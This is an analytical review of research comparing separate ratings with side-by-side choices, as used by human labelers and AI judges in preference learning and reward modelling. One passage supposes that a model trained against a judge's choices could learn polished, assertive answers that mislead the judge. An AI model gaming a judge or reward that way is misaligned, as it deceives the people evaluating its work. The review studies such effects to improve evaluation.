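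A selective-attention model trained on the paired judgments predicted the full rankings better than a standard Bradley–Terry model with the same features on six of seven test sets. On a second dataset, of shoe comparisons, the two models performed about equally well. Selective attention seems to matter for only some judgments.

Xing shows that scores can reproduce the choices exactly only if the log-odds of the choices sum to zero around every loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A. When they don't, training still produces scores. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones, with each pair's error weighted by how often the pair appears in the data.

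The fitted scores can rank items in the wrong order even when the majority prefers the better item in every pair. Xing gives an example with a best, a middle and a worst item. With one choice of numbers, labelers pick the best over the middle item 60% of the time, the best over the worst 60% of the time, and the middle over the worst 88% of the time. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.11 for the middle item, 0.98 for the best and 0 for the worst. The middle item comes first because its 88% win rate over the worst gives it the most wins overall. If the dataset contains the best-middle pair twice as often as each of the other pairs, the best item comes first, with a score of about 1.09 to the middle item's 1.00.

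*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) explains why the fitted scores depend on which answers are compared. If both answers in each pair are drawn at random from the same source, the scores correctly predict how often each answer beats a typical answer from that source, but not necessarily how often it beats any particular rival. The paper proves that whenever the scores fail to match all the choices, a different mix of answers would have produced different scores.

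In Xing's example, the difference between the best and worst items is the largest of the three, but labelers find it hard to notice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a vote near 50% means that two answers are about equally good, but it could also mean that labelers missed an important difference. They can miss one even in joint evaluation, and votes alone cannot distinguish the two cases. In a separate dataset of visual judgments, Xing found that response times contained information about the size of a difference that was missing from the choices.

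Real votes do break the rule about loops slightly. Xing examined 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 models. Contradictory loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score was correct and only chance produced loops. Chance would produce an excess that large about once in 125 times. The loss in accuracy was tiny. Selective attention is not the only possible cause, since these votes combine many people and prompts.

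Disagreement between people can have the same effect. When labelers' preferences depend on circumstances the reward model can't observe, the fitted scores amount to a Borda count, according to earlier work that *AllotNet* (2026) summarizes. This voting rule ranks options by how often they beat the others, and adding or removing a third option can change the order of the other two.

The mix of pairs also changes as a language model improves. Early comparisons may pair a complete answer with a poor one, while later ones pair two polished answers. If labelers attend to whatever differs, the reward model could learn mostly about completeness from the early pairs and mostly about tone from the later ones. A model that takes both answers as input and predicts the winner can represent these choices without giving each answer a single score. But it still learns from joint judgments, so it also picks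 up any irrelevant detail that the comparison made noticeable.

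## Experiments with ratings and choices on the same answers

The two-attribute model shows how a reversal could arise, but measuring how often reversals happen requires real answers judged in both formats. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues made the first such comparison for language-model feedback and found that ratings and choices disagree about 60% of the time. Most of those disagreements are ties in one of the two formats, and noise could explain many of the others. The reward models they trained on each kind of feedback are better evidence that the two formats favor different qualities in an answer.

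### The 2023 comparison

The researchers started with about 5,200 instructions, most of them from Dolly, a public collection of requests written by people. Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, wrote five answers to each instruction, each up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) long. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo then gave 24,600 ratings from 1 to 7, seeing one answer at a time, and picked the better answer in 46,500 pairs. For both tasks, it was instructed to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers showed it each pair twice, with the order swapped, and recorded a tie whenever its pick changed.

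Twenty-six workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk judged a sample of 500 pairs of answers. Thirteen rated single answers and 13 chose between paired answers, with four people judging each of the 1,000 answers and each of the 500 pairs. The ratings were not entirely separate evaluations, because each rater scored about 300 answers on average and could have seen both answers to the same instruction at different times. Workers who compared answers could call a pair equally good or bad, but were instructed on the form to do so sparingly.

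To compare ratings and choices, the researchers used three workers' judgments of each item. They averaged each answer's three ratings, rounded the average to a whole number, and treated the higher-rated answer in each pair as preferred. For choices, they took the majority vote. The table groups the results by how the two formats relate.

| Separate ratings | Side-by-side choices | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
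|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| One answer wins | The same answer wins | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie | One answer wins | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| One answer wins | Tie | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| One answer wins | The other answer wins | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The first two rows are agreements, which make up 40.6% of pairs for people and 42.0% for GPT-3.5. The remaining 59.4% for people and 58.0% for GPT-3.5 are disagreements. The paper's introduction swaps the two disagreement figures, but this doesn't affect the argument.

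### Ties, noise and reversals

Only the last row of the table can contain reversals. It covers 14.2% of the pairs that people judged, or about 71. A further 45.0% were a tie in one format and had a winner in the other. For GPT-3.5, the figures are 8.9% and 49.1%. Among pairs that had a winner in both formats, ratings and choices gave opposite winners 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. If ratings and choices were unrelated, the figure would be about 50%.

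People's ratings produced ties in 40.8% of pairs, compared with 30.9% for their choices, even though the raters were not trying to mark answers as equal. Many of the ties in the ratings come from the response scale. About 80% of ratings were above 4, so most answers shared the three highest scores. Rounding added more ties, since averages of 5.67 and 6.33 both become 6.

GPT-3.5's tied choices arose differently. Its instructions didn't let it call two answers equal, so every tie is a pair where it changed its pick when their order changed. This happened in 47.1% of pairs. Some of these answers may have been equally good, but a tie shows only that the order determined GPT-3.5's choice.

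Reversals are harder to separate from noise. The researchers compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others and reported 62.7% agreement, counting half a point whenever only one side called a tie. Agreement between people's ratings and choices was 40.6% without these half points and 63.1% with them. With half points included, switching format caused no more disagreement than switching to another worker.

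The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 63.1% measures agreement between two groups of three workers, and a group's verdict should be steadier than a single worker's. If noise were the only cause, the groups should probably have agreed more often, so format may have a real effect. But ratings may also be noisier than choices, which would lower agreement between formats even without any reversal.

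A short calculation shows how much depends on the missing number. Suppose noise alone would make ratings and choices pick opposite winners in a fraction d of pairs, and a fraction s of pairs truly reverse. Noise hides some reversals as well as creating false ones, so:

observed contradictions = d·(1 − s) + (1 − d)·s

s = (observed contradictions − d) / (1 − 2d)

People's ratings and choices contradict each other on 34% of these pairs. The share that truly reverse depends on d, the rate at which noise alone would produce contradictions. If d is 10%, about 30% of the pairs truly reverse. That share falls to about 24% if d is 20%, and to about 11% if d is 30%. If d is 34%, noise could explain all the contradictions without any true reversals. Noise would produce that many if each group of three people picked the better answer 78% of the time and the groups' errors were independent.

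Bansal and colleagues did not have a second group judge the same items in the same format, which would have given an estimate of d. A later experiment suggests that d could be large, although it tested individuals, and a group of three would be more consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The remaining 32% may include some pairs that people called equal the second time.

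The pairs in the 2023 study were probably harder than most, because both answers came from the same small model. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, studied a related source of instability. They had two models summarize each of 100 news articles several times, then showed raters five different pairs of summaries per article. Raters favoured the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that language models' scores match human judgments less well when people consider the answers similar in quality, for both absolute ratings and pairwise preferences.

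The contradictory pairs in the 2023 data look nearly tied. When ratings favored one answer and choices favored the other, the two answers' ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when the formats agreed. If these are differences between rounded scores, at least 72% of the contradictory pairs were only one point apart. A single worker's rating typically differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points. Choices were also more evenly split on the contradictory pairs. Noise would produce this pattern, but so would a small change in the weight people give some quality, since both mostly affect nearly tied pairs.

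The paper's stability checks don't rule out substantial noise. The researchers drew different sets of three workers from the four who had judged each item, and the overall disagreement rate varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. But any two of these sets share at least two workers. The overall rate can also be stable when there is a lot of noise, just as a fair coin reliably lands heads about half the time over many flips.

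For GPT-3.5, ordinary randomness is a less likely explanation. The researchers set it to give its most probable answer and counted a choice only if it stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Even so, when the model rated one answer higher, 38% of these choices contradicted the ratings. The judgments could still be arbitrary, though. The answers in the contradictory pairs differed by only 1.12 rating points on average, and a small change in the wording of the request might have reversed many of the judgments. Overall disagreement was somewhat lower with a later version of GPT-3.5, at 54%, and with GPT-4, at 50%. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 4 points.

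### What the judges wrote

Bansal and colleagues also looked for qualities that mattered more in one format than the other. According to their abstract, people rated denser answers higher but preferred more accurate ones when comparing answers. The paper's main example shows nearly the opposite.

In that example, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, built around the word "peeling". Neither answer contained a blank. One asked which of two people was better at peeling oranges, then stated the solution. The other was a story of about 60 words in which one person asked the other for a sip of orange juice. Two of the three workers who compared the answers chose the story. One thought it made more sense, and the other called the shorter answer "kind of boring in comparison". Workers who rated the answers separately gave the story 2, 1 and 2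 and the shorter answer 4, 4 and 5. They criticized the story for its length and for breaking the rules.

The same thing happened with a request to explain the video game series *Age of Empires* using a supplied passage. One answer summarized the passage and the other mostly copied it. All three workers who compared them chose the copy because it had more information. Workers who rated the answers separately gave the summary an average of 5 and the copy 4. One of them complained that the copy "simply copies the input".

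Both answers also broke off mid-sentence, presumably because of the length limit. Four of the six people who rated the answers separately mentioned this, but none of the three who compared them did. A flaw that both answers share gives no reason to choose between them, so it can lower ratings without affecting choices.

These examples fit the evaluability hypothesis fairly well. A rater can check an answer against a word limit without seeing another answer, while completeness is easier to judge by comparison. But comparison doesn't always favour the better answer. Raters chose the story even though it failed the task more badly, and a reward model trained on such choices would learn to overlook instructions.

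The evidence is thin, though. The researchers collected written explanations for only 50 pairs and published a few of them. In another published disagreement, the separate ratings averaged 6 and 7 and the choice was two votes to one, which could easily be noise. Neither format shows a general preference for longer answers. Across the larger set of human comparisons, the chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and highly rated answers were about as long as poorly rated ones. Length is only a rough measure of density, but neither the abstract's account nor the opposite one has support beyond a handful of cases.

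Ratings and choices agreed when one answer was clearly better than the other. For example, one answer to a question about Manchester United's leading goal scorer named Wayne Rooney, and the other named a "Sir. Ralph Chapman". All three people who compared the answers chose Rooney, and the separate ratings averaged 7 for the Rooney answer and 1 for the other.

### Reward models trained on each format

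When a reward model learns from tens of thousands of labels, noise in individual labels should largely cancel out, but a consistent difference between ratings and choices should remain. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings, using regression, and another on its choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss. They didn't train on human feedback because they had too little of it. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the best answer to each instruction.

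People compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, again in both formats: in one test they chose the better answer, and in the other they rated each answer separately and the higher rating won. A tie counted as half a win. In the choice test, a randomly picked Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. Selecting answers with the reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and using the one trained on choices raised it to 45.1%. The table shows the gains over a random pick in both tests.

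| How people judged the selected answers | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choices | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Separate ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Each reward model did better on the test that used the format it was trained on. This suggests that each learned something about answers that matters more in its own format and carries over to new instructions. If ratings and choices were just two noisy measures of the same quality, the reward model with the better training data should do better on both tests.

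For human judges, only half of the crossover is clear. With 553 instructions, chance can move a win rate by about 2 points in either direction, and often more. When people compared answers (first row), they preferred the choice-trained model's selections by 5.9 points, which is at the edge of what chance could produce. When they rated answers separately (second row), the 0.7-point advantage for ratings-trained selection was effectively a tie.

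The sizes of gains in different rows are also hard to compare because ratings produce more ties. Each tie counts as half a win, so ties pull every win rate towards 50% and make differences look smaller. The drop from 11.2 to 4.3 points therefore doesn't mean that most of the improvement was illusory. But a developer who trains on choices and tests only with choices will see a larger gain than one who tests with ratings.

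The researchers repeated the experiment in several ways with GPT-3.5 as the judge. In one, they replaced the reward model with RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller network. In another, they converted the ratings into pairs and trained both versions with the Bradley–Terry loss. In a third, they trained Alpaca on the answers the reward models selected, then had it write a single answer to each instruction. The table gives win rates against DaVinci-003.

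| Variation | Judged by | Trained on ratings | Trained on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward model | Choices | 43.9% | 47.3% |
| Smaller reward model | Ratings | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| Smaller reward model, same loss for both | Choices | 45.0% | 47.3% |
| Smaller reward model, same loss for both | Ratings | 46.0% | 42.0% |
| Alpaca trained on selected answers | Choices | 42.0% | 43.3% |
| Alpaca trained on selected answers | Ratings | 44.0% | 43.0% |

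In all six rows, the reward model trained on the same feedback format as the test does better. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be chance, and the six results are not independent because the two versions of the smaller reward model share the same choice-trained model. The middle two rows are the most informative because they rule out the loss as the only cause. The labels must also have differed in a way that a reward model could learn. Converting the ratings meant discarding ties, which were more than half of the pairs, yet the model trained on the converted ratings still did better on the ratings test.

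GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the verdicts in these six rows, so the verdicts may only reflect its own habits. This concern is weaker for the human choices, because people who had no part in the training labels preferred the answers that GPT-3.5's choices had helped select. Choices differ from ratings in both mode and scale, so none of these tests shows which difference matters.

### Ratings given with both answers in view

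HelpSteer2-Preference, a 2024 dataset from Wang and colleagues, lets us compare ratings and choices with less interference from whether answers are judged jointly or separately. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before giving their preference. The introduction describes the answers as "rated individually", but the researchers' account of the procedure makes clear that annotators could see both throughout.

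The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated closely (0.90) with how strongly annotators preferred one to the other. When annotators called one answer much better, its rating was usually 3 or 4 points higher, and when they called it slightly better, the difference was most often one point.

Annotators still preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. These preferences are not reversals, because the ratings favored neither answer. Annotators may have chosen based on another quality, such as clarity. The guidelines also required them to prefer the shorter answer if two seemed otherwise tied, so some of these preferences may reflect that rule rather than a difference the annotators cared about.

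The preferences did contain information that the ratings lacked. Trained separately, the best regression and Bradley–Terry models scored 93.0 and 92.7 on RewardBench. Training the regression model further on the preferences raised its score to 93.7, and exaggerating the effect of this second stage raised it to 94.1. When the second stage instead used pairs made from the ratings, the score did not improve (92.9). These differences are small, and part of them could come from the researchers' use of RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report.

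Training a language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, gave a larger difference. The table shows results for real preferences and for pairs made from ratings on three tests, all judged by a version of GPT-4.

| Test | How the AI judge responds | Trained on real preferences | Trained on pairs made from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Compares two answers | 40.4 | 32.6 |
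| Arena Hard | Compares two answers | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| MT-Bench | Scores an answer from 1 to 10 | 8.66 | 8.61 |

Real preferences helped considerably in the two tests that use comparisons but hardly at all in MT-Bench, which uses scores. This resembles the advantage in the 2023 study of training and evaluating in the same format, although MT-Bench has only 160 prompts and strong models all get similar scores on it. The response scale can apparently affect training even when annotators always see both answers, if only because a forced choice captures distinctions that a five-point rating misses.

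### Is it the mode or the scale?

The two datasets suggest that whether people see answers alone or side by side affects how they rank them more than the response scale does. In the 2023 study, both the viewing mode and the scale changed, and ratings and choices agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the viewing mode stayed the same, and ratings and preferences were nearly interchangeable except where the ratings tied.

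A small experiment in the appendix to the 2023 paper supports this. Bansal and colleagues collected a third set of judgments, in which annotators saw both answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. The original ratings used the same scale, so only the mode changed. The joint ratings disagreed with the separate ones on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as choices had. The researchers suggest that annotators focus on different qualities when they see two answers. But they don't report how many of the disagreements were ties, or how often a second round of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first. Noise could have produced much of the 58%, and much of the original figure.

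There are several other reasons why HelpSteer2-Preference would show more agreement, even if mode had no effect:

- The same annotators gave the ratings and the preferences in one sitting, so they could make the two consistent. The 2023 study used different people for each format.
- Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement. Before this cleaning, agreement between annotators on the preferences was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The cleaning raised it to 0.84.
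- The annotators had detailed guidelines that ranked the criteria by importance, with following instructions first and correctness second. The Mechanical Turk workers had a short list of qualities and their own judgment.
- A correlation gives most weight to large differences, which are easy to get right in any format. The 2023 figure counts every close call as fully as an obvious one.

A better test would keep the judges and the answers the same and change one thing at a time. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this. Professional translators judged Chinese–English and English–German translations of news in three formats. In the first, they marked and graded the errors in one translation at a time. In the second, they did the same with two translations side by side. In the third, they only said which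 of two translations was better. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats. The table shows how often two formats put a pair of translations in the same order, counting ties and averaging over the two language pairs.

| What changed between the formats | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Mode only: marking errors in one translation or in two side by side | 63.5% |
| Scale only: marking errors or choosing, always side by side | 62.8% |
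| Both: marking errors in one translation or choosing between two | 55.4% |

In this study, scale mattered about as much as mode, and changing both reduced agreement more than changing either alone. This suggests that mode alone doesn't explain the disagreement. But counting errors differs more from choosing a winner than rating helpfulness on a five-point scale does, so the study may exaggerate the usual effect of scale. As in the other studies, nobody repeated the same format to measure noise.

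Song and colleagues found that separate evaluation adds noise when two translations contain the same error. Translators who saw the translations one at a time often marked the error in only one of them, which creates a false difference in quality. In Chinese–English, they marked 27% of shared errors consistently when working on one translation at a time and 68% when working side by side. In English–German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. The share of tied pairs also rose with side-by-side presentation, from 7% to 17% in Chinese–English and from 7% to 12% in English–German.

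The opposite happened in the 2023 study, where separate ratings had more ties than choices. The difference probably comes from the scales. A count of graded errors can take many values, so random slips tend to break ties, while rounding an average on a seven-point scale creates them. A high rate of ties in one format is therefore weak evidence that people see the answers as equal.

Comparison also seems to have changed what the translators noticed. In Chinese–English, they marked more major accuracy errors when translations appeared side by side. They had previously labelled some of these as problems of style or terminology, but when the researchers reviewed 50 passages, they found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked in the one-at-a-time format. An omission or mistranslation may be easier to spot beside a correct version. In English–German, the balance of errors hardly changed.

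These shifts did not add up to clear reversals between translation systems. In every Chinese–English comparison, all three formats ranked the two systems the same way. In one of the five English–German comparisons, choices favoured a different system from the other two formats, but by a margin small enough to be chance. The researchers had deliberately picked systems of similar quality, which should have made reversals easier to find but harder to distinguish from noise. The translators did the one-at-a-time marking in 2023 and both side-by-side tasks in 2024, so differences between separate and side-by-side judgments may partly reflect an extra year of experience. This does not affect the comparison between marking and choosing side by side.

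*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how noise differs between formats. Fifteen experts rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, on qualities such as brushwork and composition. Five experts judged each type of painting in both formats. Agreement between the experts' rankings, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality. The difference remained when the researchers equalized the number of judgments in each format, and it tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

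If the same holds for written answers, separate ratings would contradict choices fairly often even if nobody's values changed with the format. But higher agreement among experts doesn't show that comparisons capture the right qualities, because a distraction that affects everyone the same way also increases agreement. Mode and scale also changed together in this study, and Zhao and colleagues measured consistency within each format, not reversals between formats.

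Nobody appears to have tested every combination of mode and scale on human judgments of chatbot answers, or to have repeated the 2023 study in full with recent models. None of these experiments collected separate choices, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer.

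## What AI judges notice when they compare

AI judges make it easier to study how comparison changes judgments. A researcher can show a judge the same answer alone, beside another answer or slightly altered, and the judge has no memory of earlier requests. Two recent sets of experiments did this, and their results seem to conflict. Separate scores were more reliable than choices in one, but choices were far more useful for picking good answers in the other.

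### Adding style to the losing answer

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) studied distractor features, properties of an answer that are irrelevant to the judge's criterion but may still sway the verdict. The judges were four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with at least 70 billion. Each judge compared pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders, and could pick either answer or call a tie. It also rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7.

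The first experiment used pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The researchers recorded which answer each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in an assertive, wordy or flattering style. They told this model to keep the factual content unchanged, including any mistakes. In one example, the original answer to a puzzle about bus passengers gives a total of 15 instead of 38, and the assertive version calls it "indisputable" that 15 people boarded. The table shows how often the judge switched to the rewritten answer.

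| Style added to the losing answer | Choices that flipped | Scores that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The four judges gave similar results, with flips in 32% to 38% of choices and 9% to 10% of scores.

Some of the 35% may have little to do with style. The researchers rewrote only losing answers, so any change to a close verdict could only help the rewritten answer. A neutral rewrite would have shown how often this happens. MT-Bench questions are also open-ended, so a judge could reasonably treat tone as part of an answer's quality.

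A second dataset avoids the problem of tone. It has 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions, such as using bullet points or including certain keywords. A program can check whether an answer follows them. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting and paired answers that followed every instruction with restyled versions that also did, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The judges' scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. When choosing between the two answers, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the instructions offered that option.

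The researchers then made one answer worse by having it break one, two or all three instructions. When neither answer had added style, the two larger judges usually ranked the compliant answer first in both formats, especially when the other broke several instructions. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of their choices when it broke one or two instructions, but barely changed the accuracy of their scores.

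### Picking the better answer

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested how well an AI judge picks the best of several answers to the same prompt. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, and most answers came from versions of Llama. Each answer already had a quality label from 0 to 1, which served as the reference. GPT-5 scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100 and compared 7,000 pairs directly.

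The last row of the table gives the share of the possible gain that each method captured. Picking at random would capture 0%, and always picking the answer with the higher reference label would capture 100%.

| Result on the same 7,000 pairs | Separate scores | Side-by-side choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, leaving out ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of the possible gain captured | 21.1% | 61.2% |

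Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although the reference label favoured one. When it compared the two answers directly, it almost always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% for pairs with close reference labels to 94.1% for pairs with labels far apart. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart, even though it gave them the same score when it judged them separately.

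The overall figures overstate the judge's ability, because 500 of the pairs include a deliberately unhelpful answer that is easy to spot. The two formats also had different instructions. The comparison prompt discouraged ties unless the answers were "truly indistinguishable", and it listed relevance as a criterion where the scoring prompt listed accuracy. The reference labels are also imperfect, and if they partly reflect the same superficial qualities that sway GPT-5 in comparisons, the 78.5% overstates how often it noticed something important.

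The advantage of comparisons over scores was less certain when GPT-5 had to pick the best of four answers. On 3,741 prompts, adding up the available comparisons captured 51.3% of the possible gain, while scores captured 20.7%. But almost none of these prompts had comparisons for all six pairs of answers. When Landesberg ran all six on smaller samples, comparisons did worse than scores.

| Judge, picking the best of four | Prompts | Gain captured by scores | Gain captured by all six comparisons |
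|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. The GPT-5 result is weak evidence because the sample was clearly unusual in some way. GPT-5's scores captured 79.8% of the gain on these 40 prompts but only 21.0% on the full set of 5,000. Still, the results suggest that a method that works for two answers may not work as well for four.

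### Why both findings can hold

Comparing answers makes a judge more sensitive to small differences, whether or not they are relevant. This led to mistakes in the first study, where the researchers created differences that should not have counted, but it helped in the second, where the answers often differed in quality. A coarse score misses both kinds of difference, so it looks robust in the first study and uninformative in the second.

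In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found both patterns with the same judges. They used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary MT-Bench answers and 319 pairs in which the worse answer looks polished but departs from the instructions. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, choices | Misleading pairs, scores | Misleading pairs, choices |
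|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Choosing between responses worked better than scoring them on ordinary pairs, but scoring worked better on misleading pairs. That advantage shrank from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 points, or about six pairs, for the strongest. Judges from 2026 may be harder to mislead than any of these.

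The better format therefore depends on how the answers in a pair tend to differ, which training can change. Answers from an untrained model probably vary in quality for ordinary reasons, but those from a model trained against a judge's choices may come to resemble the misleading pairs. Tripathi and colleagues made answers from the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard more assertive, and those models climbed sharply in a ranking based on an AI judge's choices. A ranking based on scores changed less. The researchers edited existing answers, so this doesn't show that a model would discover the tactic by itself.

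### A preference that scores did not show

A study of AI judges that listen to speech found a preference that appeared when the judges chose between clips but not when they scored them. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) took 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one more detailed, and generated each pair in the same synthetic voice. The judges were supposed to assess the quality or naturalness of the speech.

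All five judges that could compare clips favoured the richer sentence, which won 70.7% of the time on average, counting a tie as half a win. When clips were scored separately, richer sentences had no consistent advantage, and one judge's scores leaned towards the concise ones. Length alone did not cause the preference for richer sentences. Adding silence to the concise clip to match the richer one's length did not help it win, and neither did repeating the sentence.

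People also compared some of the pairs and favoured the richer sentence 54.7% of the time, close enough to an even split to be chance. The judges' preference therefore wasn't simply one that people share but the scores didn't reflect. The human sample was small, with 15 listeners and 18 pairs of this kind.

Judges' written explanations don't reliably reveal what decided a comparison. In the speech study, one judge preferred louder clips and clips without added silence, but its explanations cited general qualities such as naturalness and never used words such as "loud" or "silence". Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations for wrong choices and found that in 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaws in the worse answer but picked it anyway.

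### Are the scores robust or only coarse?

The 9% figure could mean that judges disregard style when they score answers separately, or that the scores are too coarse to register any small change. Counting flips also favours separate scoring. On a whole-number scale, an answer that trails by one point has to gain two to take the lead, because gaining one only produces a tie.

The high rate of ties on matched answers is just as ambiguous. Every answer in that test followed every instruction, so a judge that gave nearly all of them 7 would do very well. Tripathi and colleagues describe a finer score, which is the average of the numbers from 1 to 7 weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Exact ties would be rare on that scale, so the reported ties are probably between whole-number scores.

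Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, give direct evidence that separate scores can be insensitive to size. They asked language models to rate how winning or losing amounts from £0.20 to £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. Unlike the other studies here, theirs changed only the evaluation mode and kept the response scale the same. They fitted curves that made the strength of the rating proportional to the amount raised to a power, ρ. When ρ is 1, the curve is a straight line. When ρ is near 0, it is almost a step, so any win gets nearly the same high rating.

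Two models rated the amounts in all three conditions shown in the table. The last column follows from the formula, since doubling the amount multiplies the rating by 2 to the power ρ.

| What the model saw | Approximate ρ | Effect of doubling the amount |
|---|---|---|
| One amount per request | 0.16 to 0.20 | Rating rises by 12% to 15% |
| One amount, plus its own earlier ratings | 0.34 to 0.56 | Rating rises by 27% to 47% |
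| All the amounts together | 0.87 to 0.98 | Rating rises by 83% to 97% |

The change resembles the one that occurred when students learned the range of scores on Jane's exam. It also fits Hsee and colleagues' view that joint and separate evaluation are ends of a continuum, since earlier ratings provide part of the information that a full comparison would. The models showed the same pattern when they rated changes in a share price.

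In the speech study, one judge similarly gave exactly the same average score to clips before and after a 6-decibel increase in volume, but favoured the louder clip when it compared the two. Another gave 86% of clips the same score after the researchers added a second of silence at each end, yet the version with silence won only 7% of comparisons. Both judges score from 1 to 5. A reward model without such a short scale gave clearly lower scores to clips with added silence.

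Giving the judge more numbers to choose from does not fully prevent ties. GPT-5 could use 101 numbers in Landesberg's main test but used only about 20, and 66.5% of pairs tied. Having only 20 levels was probably not the main problem, because replacing a continuous score with 20 levels in a simulation reduced the captured gain only from 57.6% to 54.9%. GPT-5 apparently gave many answers the same few scores. In a sample of 500 prompts, averaging five scores for each answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

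*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges' scores conflict with their choices. It counted a conflict whenever the two formats disagreed, including when only one had a tie. With scores from 1 to 5, conflict rates ranged from 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B to 36.7% for a much smaller Llama model. The researchers then had the judges use a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Conflicts fell to 14.9% for the larger model and 29.2% for the smaller one, so coarse scores explain only some of the disagreement. Not all the remaining conflicts are reversals, because the researchers counted a choice as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers.

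Two results suggest that scores can also be more robust to misleading style. Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted scores on their misleading pairs, so rounding should not have hidden small differences, and scores still did better than choices. The experiment with broken instructions is stronger evidence, because rounding can create a tie but can't reverse a ranking. If a judge comparing two answers thinks the compliant one is worth 5.6 and the assertive one that breaks an instruction is worth 5.8, rounding turns both into 6. Yet scores kept ranking the compliant answer first in tests where choices often favoured the assertive one, so style must have had less influence, relative to following instructions, when the judges scored answers alone.

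This is evidence of a real reversal, although the response scale changed along with the mode. The evidence also covers only one kind of style, two judges and a criterion that a program can check. A broken formatting instruction is unusually easy to notice in isolation. If the worse answer had left out a useful point, judges scoring the answers separately might have missed the omission as well as the tone.

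A better experiment would match relevant and irrelevant changes by their effect on choices. Researchers could prepare versions of an answer that differ slightly in content and others that differ only in style, then keep the changes that each lead a judge to prefer the new version 70% of the time. They would next have the judge score every version alone, many times, and average the results so that rounding hid as little as possible. The useful measure is a ratio:

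relative sensitivity to style = average change in score from style / average change in score from content

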